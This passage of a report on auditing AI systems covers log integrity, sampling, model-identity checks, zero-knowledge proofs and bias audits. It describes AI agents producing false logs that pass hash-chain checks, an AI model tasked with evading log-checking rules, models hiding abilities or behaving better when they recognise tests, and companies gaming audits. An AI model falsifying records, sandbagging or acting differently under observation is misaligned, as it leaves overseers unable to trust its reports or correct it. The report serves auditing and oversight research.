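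The company may also have deleted its logs before the auditor arrives. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If an auditor starts examining the previous calendar year in February, a company that kept only six months of logs would have nothing from before August. A company that expects a yearly audit should keep its logs until the auditor has finished, as far as data protection law allows.

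ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole organisation and is strongest on follow-up. A company must keep its internal audit results, along with evidence of any failures to meet requirements and how it corrected them. The standard's final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) distinguishes documentation, which an organisation creates to operate, from records, which are evidence of results. An auditor needs both, but some of the standard's controls concern only procedures. One control, reproduced in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help*, requires a company to document "a process for recording the provenance of data". To test a claim about last year's training data, the auditor needs the entries staff made under that process.

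A company can also mark a control as not applicable, and then doesn't have to document it. The auditor should read these exclusions early because they indicate where records may be missing. The company also largely sets its own retention period for event logs, according to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*. Following the standard doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. The standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the European Commission has requested a new standard, according to its *General FAQ*.

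Appendix C is the broadest of the three lists. It includes sources that documents can't replace, such as interviews, informal conversations with employees, and "walkthroughs", in which the auditor follows a task from start to finish. It also includes letters from outside researchers and regulators who have raised concerns. But Brundage and colleagues only list what companies may provide, and they don't match each source to a claim. An auditor could use the list to draft a request for records, but would first have to work out which claims each record would help to test.

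Audit cards serve a different purpose, because they describe the audit to its readers. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed this standard format after reviewing 25 earlier papers and interviewing ten experts. A card covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are;
- what they evaluated;
- how they evaluated it;
- their access and resources;
- the integrity of the process, including who chose and paid them;
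- how others reviewed the work and how the auditors communicated it.

The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Published reports often omit this context. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They scored each report on each subject, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Only seven reports gave any details of access and resources, and none stated what changes would make its results obsolete. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a report could score well by explaining that nobody had reviewed it.

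An audit card doesn't specify what the company must hand over, so it can't replace an audit package. But a good package would make the card easier to complete, because the auditor could copy the exact system version and the limits on access from the package. This would help smaller auditors, who may find thorough reporting a burden, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge.

### A constructed example: one year of a hiring tool

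The firm and its records in this example are fictional. The firm reports that over a calendar year its tool selected 1,000 of 4,000 men and 690 of 3,000 women, as in the earlier examples. It began the year with version 4 of the tool, then released version 5 on 14 April and version 6 on 1 September. The auditor receives the package the following January and tests five claims.

| Claim | Record | Test | Result |
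|---|---|---|---|
| Over the year, the lower selection rate was at least 90% of the higher | Log of all 7,000 decisions, with the version used | Recount the decisions for the year and for each version | Supported, with a ratio of 92%, but the ratio for version 6 was 80% |
| Staff followed the bias-testing policy for every release | Release log, test reports and every version of the policy | Compare the dates with the policy then in force | Not supported: staff tested version 6 three days after release |
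| Only two named managers changed the pass mark | Change log and access logs | Match each of 12 changes to the account that made it | Not supported: one change came from an engineer's account |
| Staff answered every complaint within 30 days | Index of all 60 complaints, and the files | Draw 20 at random and check the dates | Not supported: two answers were late |
| The tool no longer marks applicants down for career breaks, a fault that last year's auditor found | Last year's report, repair record and evaluation code | Repeat last year's test on version 6 | Not supported: the fault has returned |

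The claim about selection rates is true as the firm worded it, but a customer would also want to know that version 6 selected 25% of men (250 of 1,000) and 20% of women (150 of 750). Versions 4 and 5 together selected 25% of men and 24% of women, which kept the ratio for the whole year above 90%. The auditor could find this difference because the log recorded the version used for each decision. The fault with career breaks might have caused it if more women than men had taken one, but the auditor would have to test that separately.

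The bias-testing result depends on having every version of the policy. When the firm released version 6, its policy required staff to test for bias before each release. On 10 September, the firm changed the policy to allow testing up to a week after release. An auditor who received only the current policy would have concluded that staff had followed it.

The firm's list of withheld records has one entry. Citing privacy, an employer refused to let the auditor read the CVs of its 400 applicants. The auditor could still count the decisions on those applicants from the log, but could not rerun their applications through the tool. The audit report should state this limit.

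### Box-ticking and hand-picked evidence

One objection to a standard package is that it encourages box-ticking. Staff may learn to produce twelve folders without improving the product, and a hurried auditor may check only that each folder exists. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Verma and colleagues cite Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, who described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Preparing for an audit can improve a company's records, but it can also lead staff to focus on whatever is easiest to record.

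The company assembles the package, so it can choose favourable evidence without forging anything. For example, it might include three releases that went well and leave out one that went badly. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies in AI and other fields have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report the results.

The auditor can reduce both problems by drawing the sample from a full index. The index lists the number and date of every record of a given kind, such as complaints, releases or test runs, including records the company has withheld. The auditor chooses entries and then asks for the files.

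Suppose staff at the hiring firm mishandled six of the 60 complaints. If the firm chooses which 20 files the auditor reads, it can leave out all six. If the auditor draws 20 at random, the chance of missing all six is (40/60) × (39/59) × (38/58) × (37/57) × (36/56) × (35/55), or about 8%, so the auditor has a 92% chance of drawing at least one. Random selection also gives staff a reason to keep every file in order, because they don't know which ones the auditor will read.

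Random sampling is much less likely to find an isolated problem. If staff had mishandled only one complaint, the auditor would miss it two times in three. The auditor should therefore also select some files deliberately, such as complaints that mention discrimination or that staff closed on the day they arrived.

The auditor also needs the right to request more evidence. After finding two late answers to complaints, for example, the auditor might request every complaint from the same months to see whether the problem was wider. The contract should set a deadline for the company to respond to such requests.

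For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend guarding against selective disclosure by randomly sampling logs, comparing a company's public and private documents, and protecting employees who report concerns. But sampling from an index takes little enough work to include in an ordinary audit of a hiring tool, so there is little reason to reserve it for frontier developers.

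The company could leave records out of the index, so the auditor must check it against other sources. The auditor also can't sample a decision that nobody wrote down, which is one reason to interview staff. Without a package, though, the company would still decide which records to mention, and the auditor would have to use part of the audit window to find out which records exist.

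## How an auditor checks that the records are true and complete

Because the company assembles the audit package, the auditor must check the records before relying on them. Suppose the hiring firm provides a report of a bias test on version 6 of its tool. The report is authentic if staff wrote it when they say they did and nobody has altered it since. The set of reports is complete if it includes every test. The auditor must also check correspondence, which is whether the system staff tested is the one employers use.

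### Testing in two directions

Accountants test records in two opposite directions. In vouching, as it is usually called, the auditor starts from a reported figure and looks for the evidence behind it, which tests whether the recorded events really happened (occurrence). In tracing, the auditor starts from evidence of events and checks that each one appears in the records. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* describes this as a test of completeness, which the accountancy body ACCA defines as whether "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded".

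In the earlier example, the hiring firm reported selecting 690 of 3,000 women. To check that figure, the auditor picks entries from the firm's log and looks for the matching applications in the employers' files. This would expose invented selections. But if 3,150 women applied and the log leaves out 150 whom the tool rejected, every entry the auditor picks will still match a real application. The true selection rate would be 21.9%, which is 88% of the men's rate and below the 90% the firm promised.

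The auditor can find the gap by starting from the employers' files instead of the log. If the auditor draws 60 women's applications from those files at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is missing from the log. Vouching can't reveal the gap, however many entries the auditor checks, because the omitted applications aren't in the log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an agent's log alone cannot show whether the agent left something out. In one possible history of a month, an AI agent sent two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sent a third without permission and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor can't tell from it which one took place. A single unauthorised email would disprove the claim that every email had permission, but to support the claim, the auditor needs a source that would have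 revealed any violation.

The second source must be independent of the people whose records the auditor is testing, but its information often reaches the auditor through the company. Under tighter rules from the US audit regulator (PCAOB 2025), financial auditors must find out where outside electronic information came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it. The rules apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An AI auditor could avoid much of this work by getting the employers' files directly from them.

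### How a log can reveal later changes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file or text. Any change to the input almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and with a well-designed hash nobody can in practice find another input with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each log entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, also numbers the entries so that missing ones are noticeable.

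Suppose the hiring firm logs selection ratios of 96%, 80% and 91% from three bias tests. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new ratio and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Ratio logged | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 80 to 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0 × 7 + 96 = 96 | 96 |
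| 2 | 80 | 96 × 7 + 80 = 752, so 52 | 96 × 7 + 92 = 764, so 64 |
| 3 | 91 | 52 × 7 + 91 = 455, so 55 | 64 × 7 + 91 = 539, so 39 |

If a manager later changes the bad result from 80 to 92, an auditor who recalculates entry 2 gets 64, while the log still contains 52. If the manager replaces the 52 with 64, the mismatch moves to entry 3. If the manager also replaces the 55 with 39, the chain is consistent again and the auditor can't detect the change from the log alone.

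The auditor therefore needs a copy of the last fingerprint that the firm can't alter. If the firm sent "55" to an outsider on the day of the third test and the log now gives 39 for that entry, the log must have changed since. The outside copy also reveals deletions from the end of the chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that the remaining entries still verify after such a deletion. If someone deletes entry 3, however, the chain ends at 52, which doesn't match the outsider's 55.

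To get a trusted timestamp for this outside copy, the firm sends the latest fingerprint to an independent service, which attaches the time and signs the result. The timestamp proves that the log existed in that form by then, but not that staff wrote each entry promptly. If the first timestamp is from September, staff could have waited until August to write an entry about events in March. With daily timestamps, the auditor can check that an entry dated 3 March was in the log by that night.

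A digital signature shows who approved a log. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed the log and that the log hasn't changed since. But if the firm holds the secret key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again, so a signature doesn't replace the outside copy.

### Logs that were wrong from the start

These methods protect an entry only after it is written. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing fingerprints of agents' records on a blockchain, acknowledges that the fingerprints can't show whether a record is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar system that doesn't aim to guarantee complete records. A log may also be missing because nobody turned logging on. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Amazon's Bedrock service for running AI models doesn't log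 requests by default.

Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented case. A firm's AI agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that lists three external emails with attachments, and the log passes every check. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four. The auditor finds the omission by tracing from the gateway's records to the log, but this doesn't show its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email, or a person may have used the same account, so the auditor needs another record to tell which happened.

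AI agents can leave false records, as happened in an incident at OpenAI. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, usually writes the only account of what the agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They also made one harness write false logs in 28 runs. Half the logs left out a reply from the model, and the other half included an invented sentence. All 28 passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

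The researchers also found unplanned gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omitted some of the model's actions from its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, though each log still looked complete. It had rejected certain replies from the model without recording the replies or the rejections.

Reading a log closely is a poor way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues made a small, careful change to each of 115 logs and showed the altered and original versions to readers. By majority vote, human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals as altered. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals.

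Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed separate software between the harness and the model to copy every message, and also recorded the programs the agent ran. They compared this ledger with the harness's log in both directions, as an accountant would, to find entries that had been left out of the log and entries that had been invented or altered. With rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier round, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs before the researchers widened its list of exceptions.

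An AI model was given the rules for checking records and asked to get false entries past them. It found a gap in the first version of the rules, but after a one-line fix, all 50 of its new attempts failed. The tests covered short coding tasks on five harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), so other kinds of agent may be harder to check.

The ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. In this experiment, the model's supplier had its own copies of all 708 messages in one set of runs, and they matched the ledger exactly. An auditor of a firm that rents its model could ask the supplier for such copies. A frontier developer is its own supplier, so its auditor would need to set up a second record or find customers willing to share their own records.

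### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An auditor with access to the developer's servers can check whether the model answering customers has the same weights as the model that was tested. The auditor calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each set of weights. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same. The auditor should calculate the second hash, from the servers that answer customers, personally or watch someone do it, because the company could otherwise copy the first hash. The hash doesn't cover filters, standing instructions or a pass mark unless the auditor includes those files.

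Without that access, the auditor can send the same questions to the tested model and to the public service and compare the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists substitutions the test might need to detect, including a smaller model from the same family and a compressed copy of the tested model. Language models often choose words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many answers statistically. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests can also flag a legitimate change of settings as a different model. A mismatch therefore gives the auditor reason to ask the company for an explanation, while matching answers are only moderate evidence that the models are the same.

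The signed fingerprint from a secure enclave, described earlier, can also show which model is answering customers, if the company runs its public service on chips with such an enclave. The auditor still has to trust the chip maker, and according to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises for its H100 chips. A fingerprint from one server doesn't show which model the others are running, so the auditor needs one from every server or from a random sample.

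### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from switching to different ones later. It then writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that the committed weights, the question and the answer satisfy them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the verifier can check this without repeating the calculation. In one common method, the verifier checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds, sending a random challenge in each, and a company that lied about the sum would almost certainly fail the check.

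These proofs have become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles a model that has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. The table's figure for zkPyTorch comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The systems used different hardware and settings, so their speeds are not directly comparable.

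| System | Weights in the model | Proving speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | About 22 seconds for one run of the model | Xia and colleagues |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | 111 tokens per second | Solberg |

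Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system processing the same text. Few companies would pay to prove every answer, but an auditor needs proofs for only a sample. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, 1,000 proofs would cost $64. If the auditor chose the requests at random after the company had answered them, and every proof was valid, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of answers came from another model. The auditor should get the answers from customers, since the company could otherwise supply different answers from the ones it sent them.

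Neither system is ready for this use at a typical AI company. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token. Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals. With Sable, the two versions have the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The proofs would describe the output customers receive only if the company served them the whole-number version.

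Song is trying to remove that obstacle by proving random samples of the ordinary calculation. At its default settings, the method is designed to catch a response only if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, broke the rules. The full system has so far proved answers from a model with 600 million weights, taking about 450 seconds per answer.

Proofs can also connect a test result to a particular model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor chooses the test inputs and the developer proves how well the committed model performs on them. Xia and colleagues report that one 512-token test of a 13-billion-weight model takes 131 seconds. If the developer later proves that its answers to customers came from the same committed model, the auditor knows that the test result applies to the model in use.

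### Misleading evidence of fairness

A company can present a system as fairer than it is, which researchers call fairwashing, even if the auditor has identified the right model. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted answers, described earlier, showed that this can be hard to detect from the model's responses alone.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) analyses an audit that compares the company's answers with a second source. For a hiring tool, the second source could be the decisions that applicants received. A company with an unfair tool must alter many of its answers to pass the fairness test, and the auditor is then likely to notice that the two sources disagree. The chance of detection rises with the share of altered answers and with the accuracy of the second source.

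The auditor needs to compare many more answers if the second source makes mistakes. Suppose the company alters 5% of its yes-or-no answers. If the second source is always right, the auditor needs to compare 59 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered answer. If the source is wrong 10% of the time, it will disagree with 10% of an honest company's answers and 14% of the dishonest company's. The auditor then needs about 700 comparisons for a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest company.

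An auditor without a second source can use prior knowledge of how the system should treat certain cases, and investigate answers that don't fit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops this idea, but notes that designing audits to withstand advanced manipulation is an open problem. An unexpected answer may also mean that the auditor's assumptions were wrong, so the auditor should look for other evidence before accusing the company of deception.

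## Which claims an audit can support

An auditor who has established that the records are authentic and complete must still decide what they prove. The table lists six common claims, from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Commonest wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The document, with proof of when the company adopted it | Staff follow it |
| Staff followed a procedure | Records of occasions the auditor chose from a full list, and the rule then in force | The procedure works |
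| A statistic is correct | The complete data, a definition and the auditor's own recalculation | The figure will hold for other people |
| The system behaves this way in real use | A random sample of real use, or tests on the system exactly as customers receive it | It behaves the same way everywhere the company uses it |
| A dangerous ability is absent | A skilled search, with the safeguards switched off | Nobody found it, so it isn't there |
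| Neither the company nor the model is deceiving the auditor | Evidence that neither of them controls | Consistent records and good behaviour prove honesty |

### Documents and procedures

A written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives the example of the AI developer xAI. Its safety framework included a commitment to share test results, but it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

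An auditor who checks a sample of the hiring firm's releases against its bias-testing policy can conclude whether those releases followed the policy, and can extend that conclusion to other releases only as far as the sampling allows. The comparison doesn't show whether the test detects bias well.

### A selection rate from 400 applicants

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants in group A and 84 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. This is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination.

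A correct recount settles a claim about only these 400 people, because the auditor has examined every decision. If the firm claims that the tool generally selects group B at no less than 80% of group A's rate, the 400 applicants are a sample, and the auditor must allow for chance.

The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose sampling error is closer to symmetrical. The standard error of the logarithm is

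√(1/84 − 1/200 + 1/100 − 1/200) = √0.0119 = 0.109.

The logarithm of 0.84 is −0.174. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.214, on either side, from −0.388 to 0.040. Converted back into ratios, the interval runs from 0.68 to 1.04. If the auditor repeated the exercise on many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

The interval includes both 0.8 and 1, so the auditor can't conclude that the tool generally passes or fails the four-fifths rule, or that it treats the groups equally. The auditor could write: "Among the 400 applicants examined, the tool selected group B at 84% of group A's rate. This sample is too small to show whether the tool's underlying ratio is above 0.8." The auditor should also tell readers that five more rejections in group B would have lowered the ratio to 0.79.

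With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.76 and 0.92. The auditor could then report a difference between the groups, but would need about 3,850 applicants in each group to rule out a ratio below 0.8. The calculation also assumes that the applicants are independent of one another and typical of those the tool will be used on later. The ratios that employers publish under New York City's Local Law 144 are just as uncertain when few people have applied.

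### Real use and missing abilities

A company may use the same model in several places with different safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off in contractors' conversations for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its own risk report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot could have found the filters working there and missed the gap.

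Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong to treat it as representative of the whole. For example, a company might protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model might refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with it when software splits the work into many small steps.

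Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder still, because failed attempts may reflect the tester's limits. The auditor should have at least as much skill, time and equipment as the people who might misuse the model, and should test a version without safeguards. Even then, the auditor can report only that a specified kind of search found nothing. The evidence that the model lacks the ability is stronger if the model also fails at much easier tasks that the ability depends on, unless it is failing on purpose.

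Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims only that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models grow. An auditor can assess whether the evidence justifies "unlikely", but would have no basis for saying it is certain that the models lack these capabilities.

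### Deception by the company or the model

The hardest claim to support is that neither the company nor the model is deceiving the auditor, since a company can keep false but consistent records and a model can behave better when it recognises a test. In its risk report, Anthropic claims that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases the claim on indirect evidence from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

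An auditor can make a finding of "no deception" more informative by testing the same methods on models that researchers have trained to deceive. Suppose the methods catch 60% of these models, close to the best result in the AuditBench experiments, and produce no false alarms. If the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that the real model was deceptive, a clean result should lower this to about 4%. This isn't proof, and the estimate depends on real deception being as easy to find as the planted kind.

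### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, in which each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access added | What the auditor still assumes | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, chain of thought, control of safety filters, some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
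| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, decision records, interviews across departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
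| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips and buildings, several independent audit teams | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases the conclusion mainly on evidence gathered directly. The AAL-2 auditor also checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to cheat at every chance would not rely even on AAL-3.

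AAL-4 is designed for sceptics. It could be used, for example, to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Auditors would make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in secure access and common methods. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments started soon, but they were uncertain about both dates. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most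 advanced developers.

Recent audits fall roughly in the lower half of the scale. METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 resembles AAL-1. METR had ten business days of access and could read the model's reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026. That access is closer to AAL-2 or beyond.

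One weakness of the scale is that a company could advertise AAL-1 work as an audit, even though Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it would not qualify as one under some other fields' standards. The scale also combines duration, access and scope into a single number, but these don't always rise together, so an evaluator with very deep access for three weeks has no obvious place on it. Finally, the level of the whole audit does not fit every claim within it. For example, an auditor on a short visit can establish almost beyond doubt that two sets of weights are identical.

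The levels also rank audits by the resources they use. Estimates of what auditors would detect at each level rest on expert judgement. Researchers could test these estimates by planting faults in a company's records and counting how many each team found. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if companies adopted the scale, which is another reason to test it.

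Readers also can't tell from the level how much of the evidence they will see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Deeper access can therefore give the auditor more confidence while leaving the public almost as dependent on trust as before.

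The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect companies more than the public. An AAL label could do the same if readers thought a high level meant the auditor had examined every kind of harm.

### Following a policy and having an adequate one

A procedural audit checks whether a company did what its policy requires. A substantive audit checks whether the policy, and the decisions made under it, keep the risk acceptably low. A company can pass the first and fail the second, for example by following a policy that permits dangerous releases.

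Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies often worded their policies vaguely, for example by promising to act "as appropriate" or by setting a threshold at "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". An audit report that a company followed the procedures in such a policy provides little assurance.

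Scores for outside audits varied widely. The technology company G42 scored 90% for promising yearly external compliance audits and outside advice on its assessments. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly yearly outside review, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% for promising outside tests of its security and safeguards, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework.

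The study can't show which policies are adequate. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was well designed or whether the company kept it. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy, published in October 2024, shows how the two kinds of audit can differ. Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A procedural auditor would easily catch the late tests but might miss the weak ones if the policy didn't specify the methods. The weak tests matter more because they could make a dangerous model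 look safe, although Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. The company then extended the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work, so the same delay would have complied with the new rule.

Larger changes to a policy can also change what counts as compliance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3, introduced in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the recommended standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A release that would have broken the original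 policy might comply with the current one.

The study by Stelling and colleagues covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and the company has issued five versions since. The latest listed on its website on 2 December 2026 was version 3.4, in force since July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the yearly outside review, which is still limited to procedure. It also provides for a separate external review of the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. These reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether its redactions are justified, which is much closer to a substantive audit. The other companies' scores may also be out of date, because any of them could have revised its framework since the study.

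In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion, partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Part of the argument rested on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. A procedural auditor could have missed all of these problems while confirming that Anthropic had published the report.

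For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. An auditor with that access can judge whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are true. To check both, an auditor needs the underlying records and the freedom to criticise the argument.

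The two kinds of audit also overlap, because a company's judgement about risk can determine which procedures apply. Under version 3.4, external review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report is heavily redacted and Anthropic concludes that a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can also request a review. Outsiders may disagree with the company about such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A procedural auditor who accepts the company's judgement of its models can't discover that the company skipped a required review.

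## What audits of hiring tools, platforms and public algorithms have found

Outside auditors have found problems in hiring tools, online platforms and government algorithms. There is much less evidence that anyone fixed the problems as a result, and almost none on whether fewer people were harmed. The auditors' access ranged from public websites to a hospital's patient records.

### Bias audits in New York City

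Since July 2023, employers in New York City that rely heavily on an automated hiring tool have had to publish a yearly bias audit of it. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. Over about two weeks in autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for reports from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They used only public web pages and didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send directly to applicants. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to ask whether anything was missing.

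Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit report, and 13 had published the notice that tells candidates about the tool. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's narrow definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders have no way to count the employers that don't comply.

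After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 published reports containing 386 ratios of one group's selection or scoring rate to the highest group's. Only nine ratios were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the researchers began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

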